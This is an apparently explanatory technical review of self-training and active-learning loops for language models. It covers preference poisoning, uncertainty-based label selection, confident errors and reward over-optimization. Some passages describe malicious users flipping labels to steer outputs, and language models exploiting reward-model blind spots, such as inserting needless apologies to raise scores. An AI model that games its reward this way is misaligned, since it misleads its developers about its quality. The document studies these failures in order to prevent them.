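$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right]$$

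Wei and Zhang proved that the ordinary users' expected reward still rises if the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's outputs. Users who pick at random slow the improvement but don't reverse it, because their choices are uncorrelated with anyone else's. If the correlation is negative, the guarantee no longer holds, even when real data is mixed in.

The loop can still succeed without the guarantee. In the two-type example, suppose the malicious users give B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0. According to the formula, A takes over completely if malicious users make up less than about 27% of all users. At 40%, A settles at 72% of outputs. At 50%, A and B settle at equal shares, and B takes over only above 73%.

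The same arithmetic applies when people sincerely disagree. If two equally large groups have opposite tastes, both types of output persist, so selection does not always destroy variety. Zhao and colleagues proved that variety disappears even when tastes differ, but their model redraws those differences for every output shown, which describes noisy judgement better than lasting disagreement between groups.

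Wei and Zhang tested their theory on CIFAR-10 with an artificial preference order that put planes first and trucks last. A reward model trained on preference labels selected the images. When they flipped a random fifth of the labels, the generator still produced plenty of planes and cars, although its average reward fluctuated and the results varied between runs. When they chose which fifth to flip to do the most harm, the generator shifted towards the least-liked classes, such as horses and ships. Adding real images moved the class proportions closer to the real data, but not to the preferences. The mistakes in a self-training model's labels probably fall between random flips and deliberately harmful ones, because nobody picks them to do harm, but a model tends to repeat the same mistake on similar examples.

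The loop itself can also cause systematic errors in the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses loops in which developers keep retraining the reward model on the language model's latest outputs. The language model learns to exploit the reward model's blind spots, producing poor outputs that score highly, and the feedback on those outputs reinforces the errors. In their experiments, including one on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Gauthier and colleagues prevented this by making the training objective account for the language model's influence on the next reward model.

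### Models that train on each other's outputs

Developers who collect training data from the web also collect the outputs of other companies' models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied pairs of models that train on real data, their own outputs and each other's outputs, with people selecting some of the outputs. They proved that the pair settles into a stable state if both models train on enough real data. When a model trains without a partner, a larger share of human-selected data raises its reward. They worked out whether increasing that share for one model in a pair would also raise that model's reward in the stable state.

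With two models, the answer depends on two directions in the space of the model's parameters. One is the direction in which the selected data pushes the model, and the other is the direction that raises its reward fastest. Zhang and colleagues gave a condition under which more selection is certain to help. It amounts to

$$\tan\theta < c$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions, and $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when the interaction between the models distorts directions more. If $c$ is 1, the angle has to be below 45 degrees. If $c$ is 0.1, it has to be below 6 degrees. At larger angles, more selection can help or hurt. It can hurt because some of the selected data reflects the preferences of the other model's users. It can also hurt when the data pushes in roughly the right direction, because a change in the first model alters the second, whose outputs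 then alter the first again.

Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators with conflicting artificial rewards, one for warm colours and one for cool colours. Each training set was half real images and half selected ones. They then added 2,000 selected images per round to the warm generator's 8,000, raising the selected share to 60%. This increased its reward when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool generator, but lowered it in a setting where that share was larger. When both generators depended heavily on each other, their rewards were low and the extra images made little difference.

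Selection can also do little good when the prompts don't match the task. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained one small language model to summarize long articles but gave it only short texts to train on, and trained another to paraphrase short texts but gave it only long articles. Each model's reward on its own task barely changed.

### When preferences follow the model

People's preferences can change as they use a model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions. In their mathematical model, users' preferences move slightly towards the average output each round. If the generative model trains only on selected outputs, any type of output with a large enough early lead takes over and users come to prefer it, so the result depends on where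 the loop started. With enough real data, the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts.

Wei and colleagues simulated this with an image generator and artificial users. When the users initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. We can learn little from these runs about changing preferences, because a fixed preference for planes would also have filled the output with planes. The proof also requires selected outputs to make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data at the settings used, compared with 10% in the experiment.

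The choice of real data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep a share of at least 8%. A training set with 50% real data was not enough when the real data was spread evenly over all ten classes. One-third real data was enough when they chose it to favour the four classes.

If users' preferences shift toward the model's outputs, their approval is no longer good evidence that the model has stayed close to what they originally wanted. Detecting drift would then require judgements collected before the loop began, or judgements from people who have not been using the model.

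### Labels only where the model fails

All of these results assume that selection applies throughout the synthetic data, or to a fixed share of it. None of the theorems covers active learning, where people label only the few examples that the model asks about. The closest result is by Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, who directed outside labels to the prompts that a model gets wrong. Their loop has three steps:

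1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A checker finds the correct answers, which join the training set.
3. Prompts without any correct answer go to an outside labeller, whose answers join the training set unchecked.

Amin and colleagues proved that the model eventually answers almost every prompt correctly, even if most of the labeller's answers are wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts and the labeller is right on only 10% of those it receives. With a suitable weight on the labeller's answers, the theorem guarantees 95% accuracy with high probability after 58 rounds, using about 150 answers per prompt in each round. Such poor labels are enough because the checker confirms correct answers when the model repeats them and never passes wrong ones.

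In Amin and colleagues' experiments, the labeller was a copy of the original model, and an answer key helped pick out the copy's correct answers. They trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on grade-school mathematics problems for five rounds. Training on its raw outputs reduced its test accuracy from 21.9% to 15.3%. Adding outside labels for the prompts it failed, along with its own correct answers, raised accuracy to 44.6%, compared with 42.0% when the labeller received the same number of randomly chosen prompts. On programming problems, targeting failures improved results on the training problems but not on the test. Test accuracy was 32.8% with targeting and 33.4% with random choice.

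The checker in this loop catches confident errors as well as uncertain ones, whereas a model that selects by uncertainty has no such checker. Wei and Zhang's formula, with the self-training model in place of the malicious users, gives a rough idea of what share of the labels people need to supply. When people prefer A for a kind of prompt and the model prefers B just as strongly, B takes over if people supply less than 27% of the labels for these prompts. A takes over only if they supply more than 73%.

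In the earlier example, the model mislabelled 200 of 1,000 pairs, and the developers could afford 100 human labels. If all 200 pairs are of this kind and the developers choose pairs at random, people label 10% of the 200, and B takes over. If all 100 human labels go to these pairs, people label 50% of them, and A and B end up equally common. This calculation overstates the number of labels needed if correcting one pair also improves the model's judgement of similar pairs. But if the model is confident that B is better, selecting by uncertainty could send people even fewer of these pairs than random choice would.

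## How a model chooses which examples to ask about

The most useful examples to send to the oracle are those the model has labelled wrongly, but an acquisition function has to score each example before anyone knows its true label. Most acquisition functions therefore use some form of uncertainty as a stand-in for error.

### Spread among the model's responses

One sign of uncertainty is how much the model's responses to the same prompt vary. Muldrew and colleagues measure this with predictive entropy:

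$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the model's responses to prompt $x$, and Muldrew and colleagues used $N = 8$. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model could have written many different responses, each one is improbable and the entropy is high.

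Computing the score requires only the language model itself, but the model must generate a lot of text. In one of their summarization set-ups, each round drew 8,192 prompts and ranked them by entropy before a second score picked the final 128 pairs. At eight responses per prompt, the entropy step alone required about 65,000 responses per round. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed a similar two-step procedure and found that each cycle of querying and updating took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

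Entropy also depends on things that have little to do with error. The formula adds up the negative log-probability of each token, so long responses score higher. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, contributes 10.5 to the average, and one of 300 tokens contributes 31.6, although the model is equally sure of every token. A deeper problem, which Muldrew and colleagues point out, is that entropy does not measure how well the model's judgements match the oracle's preferences. A model may have high entropy because it can write a birthday poem in many ways, and still be good at predicting which poem people will like.

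For questions with a short final answer, we can count the answers and ignore the wording. Xu and colleagues reuse the share of votes that the most common answer receives, which is 5 out of 8 in the earlier coat example. They treat a question as uncertain if its share is below a threshold, set at 4/8 or 5/8 depending on the dataset, and send the questions with the lowest shares to the oracle first. The entropy of the answers gives similar information, and is 0.95 bits for the coat question and 0 when all eight solutions agree.

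Counting answers takes almost no extra computation, because self-training by voting already generates the solutions. Xu and colleagues also found that the share correlated closely with accuracy across three sets of mathematics and physics problems, with a correlation between 0.78 and 0.91 after the first round of training and above 0.95 after the fourth. Essays and advice have no final answer to count, so they need a different score.

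### Closeness to 50%

For a preference pair, a reward model predicts the probability $p$ that people prefer response A to response B. The simplest rule is to ask about pairs where $p$ is close to 50%. One way to write this is

$$u = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.2 when $p$ is 0.9. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to teach a controller what people want from comparisons of its movements, along with a second criterion that keeps the comparisons varied. The rule needs only one reward model, or none at all with DPO, since the language model's implicit rewards also give a value of $p$.

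A model may predict a 50% chance that people prefer one response to another because it was trained on too few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more labels can reduce it. The model may also predict 50% because people are divided, in which case the prediction is correct and more labels won't change it.

Inherent disagreement is common in preference data. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical rate at which two labellers agree between 60% and 75%. If every pair of responses were equally divisive, labellers would split about 72 to 28 at the lower rate and 85 to 15 at the higher. Even a perfect reward model would then be far from certain about most pairs. Asking about the pairs it scores nearest to 50% would use the labelling budget on the most divisive ones, where a single person's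 label is close to a coin toss.

The rule also favours pairs of nearly identical responses, from which DPO learns little whichever way the label goes.

### Disagreement and expected information gain

An ensemble of reward models can separate uncertainty caused by disagreement among people from uncertainty caused by a lack of data. With enough data, the models should make similar predictions, including a shared prediction of 50% where people are divided. Their predictions differ when data are lacking.

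The simplest ensemble score is the variance of the members' predictions, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Expected information gain is a more principled alternative. It measures how much a label would be expected to reveal about which members are right. For $K$ members with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_K$, it is

$$U = h\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k)$$

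where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, in bits. The first term is the uncertainty of the ensemble as a whole. The second is the average uncertainty of its members taken singly, which would remain even if one knew which member to trust. Subtracting it leaves the epistemic part.

Suppose a ten-member ensemble evaluates two candidate pairs. One pair is two poems, and all ten members predict a 50% chance that people prefer poem A. The other is two answers to a tax question. Five members predict a 90% chance that people prefer answer A, and the other five predict 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so its closeness to 50% can't distinguish them.

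For the poems, the ensemble's entropy is 1 bit and so is each member's, so the information gain is $1 - 1 = 0$. For the tax answers, the ensemble's entropy is also 1 bit, but $h(0.9)$ and $h(0.1)$ are both 0.47, so the gain is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. The table also includes a third pair, two translations, on which all ten members predict 90%.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Closeness to 50% | Variance | Information gain |
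|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | all 50% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Tax answers | five 90%, five 10% | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| Translations | all 90% | 0.2 | 0 | 0 bits |

A label is useful because it shifts trust, by Bayes' rule, toward the members that gave the outcome a higher probability. Suppose all ten members start with equal trust and a person prefers tax answer A. The five members that gave this outcome a 90% probability gave it nine times the probability that the other five did, so their combined share of the trust should rise from 50% to 90%. A label on the poems leaves the trust unchanged, because every member gave the outcome the same probability.

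Variance and information gain often but not always agree. The variance is 0.01 whether half the members predict 40% and half 60%, or half predict 1% and half 21%. Yet the information gain is three times as large in the second case, 0.09 bits against 0.03, because a label can contradict a prediction of 1% much more sharply than one of 40%. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a common version of the variance measure that uses the members' predicted winners instead of their probabilities. With that version, an ensemble split between 49% and 51% on the poems would appear to disagree completely.

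The main drawback is having to train several models. Melo and colleagues reduced the training needed by keeping one large language model frozen and training small networks, with a few million parameters each, on its internal representations. The large model then has to process each pair only once. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, used dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network on each pass, and treated the varying outputs as an ensemble. Zhou and Biyik, who worked on simulated control tasks, confined the uncertainty to a small set of directions in the reward model's parameters, so they could draw as many versions of the model as they needed without training each one separately.

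Information gain has a weakness when labels arrive in batches, as they do with language models. The formula gives the value of one label, after which the ensemble should be retrained. If a pool contains twenty nearly identical tax questions, all twenty can score highly, although one or two labels might settle them all. Melo and colleagues blamed this redundancy, along with poor uncertainty estimates, for an earlier study's failure to find any benefit from information gain on language reward models. Their remedy was to add a second term:

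$$\text{score} = U + \lambda E$$

Here $E$ is high for prompts far from their neighbours in the language model's internal representation, and it falls as the batch fills with similar prompts. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between information and variety. $U$ stays fixed while the program builds the batch, but $E$ is updated after every choice, so picking one tax question lowers $E$ for the other nineteen. The update takes little compute because it only counts the chosen prompts nearby.

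### Upper and lower bounds on the reward

An ensemble can also score single responses instead of pairs, which helps when each prompt has many responses to choose from. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each prompt, which gives 435 possible pairs. Their reward model has several small output networks, or heads, on a shared frozen base. For each response, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\delta$ of the heads' scores give an upper and a lower bound:

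$$r^{+} = \mu + b\,\delta, \qquad r^{-} = \mu - b\,\delta$$

The constant $b$ sets how wide the bounds are. The highest plausible probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ combines the upper bound of $i$ with the lower bound of $j$, and the lowest plausible probability does the reverse:

$$p^{+}_{ij} = \sigma(r^{+}_i - r^{-}_j), \qquad p^{-}_{ij} = \sigma(r^{-}_i - r^{+}_j)$$

Rules differ in how they use these bounds. Suppose a prompt has three responses, with scores of $3 \pm 0.5$ for A, $1 \pm 1.3$ for B and $0 \pm 0.5$ for C.

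| Pair | Lowest plausible chance that the first wins | Highest plausible chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55.0% | 97.8% | 42.8 points |
| B against C | 31.0% | 94.3% | 63.3 points |
| A against C | 88.1% | 98.2% | 10.1 points |

InfoMax chooses the pair with the widest gap, here B and C, even though neither is likely to be the best response. MaxMinLCB aims to pair the best response with its strongest rival. It first picks the response whose worst-case chance of beating any other is highest, A at 55%, and then the response that could most plausibly beat it, B. DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the highest plausible chance of a win, A and C.

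Two other rules choose pairs of responses using randomly drawn scores. Double Thompson sampling draws a plausible score for every response and picks the one with the highest score, then repeats the draw to pick the second response in the pair. Double reverse Thompson sampling picks the highest-scoring response from one draw and the lowest-scoring response from the other.

DeltaUCB and double reverse Thompson sampling are unusual in selecting pairs of responses that differ widely in quality rather than pairs whose winner is uncertain. They are based on a hypothesis from earlier work that a model learns more from the difference between two responses than from how good either one is. In experiments with a large language model as the annotator, Melikidze and colleagues got better training data from these two rules than from InfoMax and similar rules. A and C make a useful training pair because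 they clearly differ in quality, even though the label will probably confirm what the reward model already predicts. These rules choose which responses to compare for each prompt, and every prompt still gets a label.

Mehta and colleagues use bounds to choose the prompts themselves. They compare the highest upper bound among a prompt's responses with the highest lower bound, and ask about the prompts where the difference is largest. Of the three responses above, A has both the highest upper bound, 3.5, and the highest lower bound, 2.5, so the difference is 1. The wide uncertainty about B doesn't affect this difference, because even B's upper bound of 2.3 is below A's lower bound. The example uses raw rewards, but Mehta and colleagues apply the rule to each response's chance of beating a random response.

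*UBP2* (2026), a method for training agents from preferences, adds the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions to their mean. With this optimistic score, the tax answers get $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$ and the poems get 0.5. The translations also get 0.9, although all members agree on them. The mean is the chance that the first option wins, so listing the translations in the opposite order would lower their score to 0.1.

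### The largest margin or the smallest

Papers give conflicting descriptions of one of the most widely used rules. Muldrew and colleagues score each pair by its margin, the difference between its two implicit DPO rewards, $|s(y_1) - s(y_2)|$. Oh and colleagues say the rule chooses the pairs with the largest margins. Xu and colleagues, who used it as a baseline called "preference certainty", say it chooses the pairs with the smallest.

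In the original paper, Muldrew and colleagues give priority to pairs with larger differences, so Oh and colleagues describe the method correctly. If Xu and colleagues ran the baseline as they describe it, they tested something close to the 50% rule, so their results for that baseline don't apply to the original method.

Asking about the pairs a model is surest of can produce large corrections, although it seems to go against the idea of active learning. The DPO gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(s(y_l) - s(y_w))$. If the margin is 3 and the oracle agrees with the model, the weight is 0.05 and the label changes almost nothing. If the oracle disagrees, the weight is 0.95. A pair with no margin gets 0.5 either way. Muldrew and colleagues expected the model to be wrong often early in training, so that large margins would bring large corrections. Among the selected pairs, they found many on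 which the model was confidently wrong, as judged by GPT-4.

This argument is incomplete. If the model is wrong on 20% of pairs with a margin of 3, their average weight is only 0.23, less than half the 0.5 given to pairs with no margin. The average exceeds 0.5 only if the model is wrong more than half the time. Large margins may still help because the responses tend to differ more, which increases the rest of the gradient. The rule also cannot distinguish between pairs before any training, because the model is identical to its reference copy and every implicit reward is zero. Accordingly, Muldrew and colleagues saw no clear difference between strategies after the first 128 labels.

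### Confident errors

Choosing examples with large margins, where the model is confident, can catch confident errors, but it also means checking confident judgements that are correct. Selecting by uncertainty skips both. Skipping confident errors matters more in self-training than in ordinary active learning, because self-training turns uncertain errors into confident ones.

At the start, the answers to the coat question have an entropy of 0.95 bits, so there is a good chance that the model will ask the oracle about it. The three updates on the wrong label in the earlier calculation reinforce the mistake and lower the entropy to 0.68, 0.40 and then 0.19 bits, so the model becomes less likely to ask the question with each update.

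In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well various uncertainty scores distinguish self-consistent errors from correct answers. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. The test used four language models' answers to science and trivia questions. For each score, they reported the chance that a random wrong answer is rated more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

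The entropy of the answers' meanings scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Scores can fall below 0.5 because a self-consistent error has almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better for self-consistent errors, scoring between 0.53 and 0.75.

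Larger models do not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of larger models' mistakes.

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models can miss errors on text unlike their training data, because all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Optimizing a language model against the ensemble pushes the model's responses towards such text.

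Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this in a formula. They split each judge's error on a response into a part that all $J$ judges share, with variance $V_c$, and a part of its own, with variance $V_u$. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = V_c + \frac{V_u}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,V_u$$

The shared part of the judges' error does not affect their disagreement. Suppose five judges score a response with $V_c = 1$ and $V_u = 0.2$. Their average error has a variance of 1.04, but their disagreement is 0.16. For a response with $V_c = 0.04$ and $V_u = 1$, the variance of the average error falls to 0.24 while the disagreement rises to 0.80. Choosing by disagreement would send the oracle the second response, which the judges already score more accurately.

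Afrin and Shihab also proved that no calculation on the judges' scores can reveal the shared error without further assumptions. If every judge scores a response two points too high, the scores are the same as if the response were two points better and the judges were right. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a human label.

A different model can supply some of that information. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal states as it read the first model's answers. For all four models, combining this classifier with a similar one trained on the first model detected self-consistent errors better than the first model's classifier alone. However, training these classifiers requires answers already marked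 right or wrong.

### Consistent answers far from verified ones

Xu and colleagues look for confident errors by measuring how far each new question is from those the oracle has already verified. They assume that a model is more likely to be consistently wrong on questions unlike those it has answered correctly.

The rule applies only to questions on which the model's answers mostly agree, meaning that the share of the most common answer reaches the threshold. For each question, the program takes the model's internal representation, a long list of numbers, and scales it to length 1 to get a vector $z$. It then finds the distance to the nearest verified example:

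$$d(z) = \min_{v \in V} \lVert z - v \rVert$$

where $V$ holds the vectors of questions from the previous round whose labels the oracle confirmed. If the nearest verified question points in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, the distance is 0.45. At a similarity of 0.5 the distance is 1. The questions with the largest distances go to the oracle. Xu and colleagues split their budget of 300 labels per round equally between these questions and the ones with the least agreement.

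In the fourth round of training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, most of the examples the rule selected were wrong: 82.6% in grade-school mathematics, 87.3% in competition mathematics and 84.2% in physics. The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the reference answers. Choosing the least consistent examples from the same group gave error rates of 70% to 74%, and choosing at random gave much lower rates.

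These rates are high partly because the model was weak. After that round, it answered only about 15% of competition problems and 16% of physics problems correctly. The difference between the rules is more informative than the rates themselves. The distance rule's error rate was 12 to 13 percentage points higher than the low-consistency rule's. With a strong model, the distance rule would probably find far fewer errors, because the model could answer many of the unfamiliar questions.

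Distance measures how unfamiliar a question is, so it misses confident errors on questions that look familiar. If the oracle has verified dozens of discount problems, the coat question will lie close to them, even if those problems required finding the sale price and this one requires finding the original price. The rule also needs verified examples, which do not exist in the first round. It uses little compute, since each question requires only one pass through the model and a search for the nearest vector.

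### How much a true label would change training

Even among wrong labels, some are more worth correcting than others. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a true label by how much it would change the training signal. Their measure, the Corrective Advantage Gap, is for GRPO, where each solution to a question gets an advantage that makes it more or less likely. They compute the advantages once from the true label, $A$, and once from the majority vote, $\tilde{A}$. The gap is the distance between the two lists:

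$$\text{CAG} = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i} (A_i - \tilde{A}_i)^2}$$

For the coat question, the true label reverses the sign of every advantage, and the gap is 5.66, the largest possible with eight solutions. If the vote is right, the two lists are identical and the gap is zero, however uncertain the model was. The table compares the gap with the entropy of the answers in five cases.

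| Eight solutions | Entropy | Corrective Advantage Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct, 3 with the same wrong answer | 0.95 bits | 0 |
| 5 with the same wrong answer, 3 correct | 0.95 bits | 5.66 |
| 5 with the same wrong answer, 3 with other wrong answers, all different | 1.55 bits | 2.83 |
| 7 with the same wrong answer, 1 correct | 0.54 bits | 5.66 |
| 8 with the same wrong answer | 0 bits | 0 |

Entropy ranks the question with no correct solutions highest. A true label for that question would stop the model from reinforcing the common mistake, but would give it nothing correct to reinforce instead. The gap is larger for the question with seven wrong solutions and one correct one, which a rule based on uncertainty would probably skip.

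Wang and colleagues also related the gap to the direction of the training update. In the simplest case, where the solutions' individual gradients are equally large and unrelated to one another, the cosine of the angle between the correct update and the one from the vote is

$$\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{\text{CAG}^2}{2G}$$

where $G$ is the number of solutions. For the coat question this is $1 - 32/16 = -1$, so the vote pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. In a case that Wang and colleagues work through, the vote picks an answer that two of eight solutions share, while a single other solution is correct. The gap is 4.41 and the cosine is about −0.22. When the gradients are uneven, the theory gives only an upper limit on the cosine, and the limit can be loose. If the most and least influential directions differ by a factor of ten, the limit in this example rises to 0.73, which leaves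 open whether the vote does any harm.

Wang and colleagues first tested the measure by computing it exactly from the answer key. They compared several selection rules and restricted each to wrong votes, so that no rule could do better just by finding more errors. Correcting the votes with the largest gaps improved the model most.

In real use, nobody can compute the gap before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues predict it with two small neural networks. The inputs are by-products of generating the solutions: the model's internal states, the lengths of the solutions, the sizes of the groups that share an answer, and the share of solutions with a usable answer. The prediction then works as follows:

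1. One network estimates the probability that the majority vote is right. The questions with the highest probabilities, between 10% and 25% of the batch in the mathematics experiments, keep their pseudo-labels.
2. For the remaining questions, the other network assumes that the vote is wrong and estimates how many of the minority solutions are correct.
3. A program computes the gap for each possible number and averages the results, weighted by their probabilities.
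4. The questions with the highest expected gaps go to the oracle, up to the budget.

Step 2 assumes that the vote is wrong. The gap then depends only on the size of the majority and the number of correct solutions outside it, so the network does not need to compute the right answer. For the coat question, the three minority solutions all give 150, so either all three are correct or none is. The gap is 5.66 if they are correct and 2.83 if not. If the network estimates a 60% chance that they are correct, the expected gap is $0.6 \times 5.66 + 0.4 \times 2.83 = 4.5$.

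The networks learn from the labels collected so far and improve as training goes on. During a short warm-up period, the method treats no vote as reliable. Wang and colleagues got worse predictions when they had a network predict the gap directly instead of the number of correct solutions. The whole procedure took about 8% more training time than random selection for a 4-billion-parameter model.

A similar calculation is possible for a preference pair in DPO. If the model's label is wrong, replacing it with the right one changes the gradient by

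$$\beta\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\right]$$

in one direction or the other. The margin drops out, because the weights for the right and wrong labels always add up to 1. The value of checking a pair that would otherwise keep its self-made label is therefore the probability that the label is wrong, multiplied by the size of this difference. A confident error is worth as much to correct as an uncertain one if the responses differ equally, and the hard part is estimating the probability of error without relying on the model's own confidence.

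The last row of the table shows a limit of the Corrective Advantage Gap. Once all eight solutions share the same wrong answer, the true label no longer changes any advantage, so the gap is zero. The measure can therefore detect a confident error only while the model still occasionally produces a correct solution. The distance rule could still send such a question to the oracle, but marking all eight solutions wrong would not give the model a correct one to learn from. Someone has to supply it, as the outside labeller did in the loop that Amin and colleagues studied.

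## Why labels have to be collected on the model's current outputs

Human labels go out of date because each one records a judgement about a response the model wrote at the time, and training then changes what the model writes. If developers collect all their labels before the first round of training, by the fifth round those labels describe responses the model may no longer produce.

### Reward over-optimization

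Between labels, a reward model scores outputs in place of people. When developers train a language model against a fixed reward model, the score it gets almost always rises. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), human approval rises with the score only for a while, and then often falls. Researchers call this over-optimization.

One cause is that choosing high-scoring responses also selects for the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the true quality of responses and the reward model's errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 responses will score about 2.5 above average, with half of that coming from real quality and half from error.

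The errors also grow as the language model moves away from the labelled responses. If the errors double, the score of the best of 16 responses rises to 3.9, while its true quality falls from 1.25 to 0.8. A developer who sees only the score would think training was going better than before.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score responses containing apologies highly. A language model can then raise its score by apologizing more, even when it has nothing to apologize for. Labels collected before training are unlikely to correct this, because few of the labeled responses contain needless apologies. Labels on the new responses would give the reward model examples of people rating needless apologies poorly.

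Preference labels for DPO also become outdated, even though DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. Once the model rarely writes anything like either response in a labeled pair, the label has little bearing on the model's current outputs.

### Correcting a learner on its own mistakes

The same problem arises in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how much harm it can do. One of their test tasks was steering a car in a racing game. Recordings of a good driver contain only the situations that a good driver gets into. If a program trained on them makes a mistake and heads for the edge of the track, it is in a situation the recordings don't cover, so it is likely to make another mistake.

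Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task, and let $\epsilon$ be the program's chance of a mistake per step in the expert's situations. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the program's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ and the expert's $J(\pi^*)$ satisfy

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ is there because the program can make its first mistake at any step, and the other because that mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before, and errs 0.1% of the time when the previous item is correct. When it relies on its own predictions, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, compared with 0.1 and 0.2 if mistakes didn't compound.

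Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), has the expert label the situations that the program gets itself into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program trains on the recording.
2. The program performs the task, and the expert marks the right action for every situation it reached.
3. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and the program retrains on the whole set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the developers keep the version that does best on a validation test.

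If the program's error rate on its own situations is $\epsilon$, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 0.1, compared with 10 under the first bound. The full guarantee for DAgger also adds a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task.

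The result depends on several assumptions. The expert must be able to label any situation the program reaches, and mistakes must be recoverable. If one mistake can ruin everything after it, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. Some version of the program must be able to do well on all the collected situations, and the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The learning algorithm must also have "no regret", which means that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues proved their guarantee for strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, unlike the losses of neural networks.

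The theorem supports fresh preference labels only by analogy, because a DAgger expert supplies the right action, whereas a preference label ranks two responses that may both be bad. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also suggests that the observed benefits of methods like DAgger may come from something other than task length.

### Labels throughout training or only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested the timing of labels directly when training agents from comparisons of short clips. They removed one part of their method at a time, keeping the number of labels at 700 for simulated robots and 5,500 for video games. In these tests, a program supplied the labels from the task's true score.

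Agents did poorly when all the labels came from the beginning of training. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part led to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless, repetitive volleys. The evidence for spreading labels over training was clearer than for choosing pairs by disagreement, which on some tasks worked worse than choosing at random.

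Meta applied the same principle on a much larger scale in *Llama 2* (2023). Human annotators compared pairs of responses in weekly batches, eventually producing over 1.4 million comparisons. Meta tuned five successive versions of the model and collected labels on the latest versions before each new round, because the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on new kinds of output. Meta was following a production schedule and not running a controlled test, so the benefit of fresher labels can't be separated from the benefit of having more of them.

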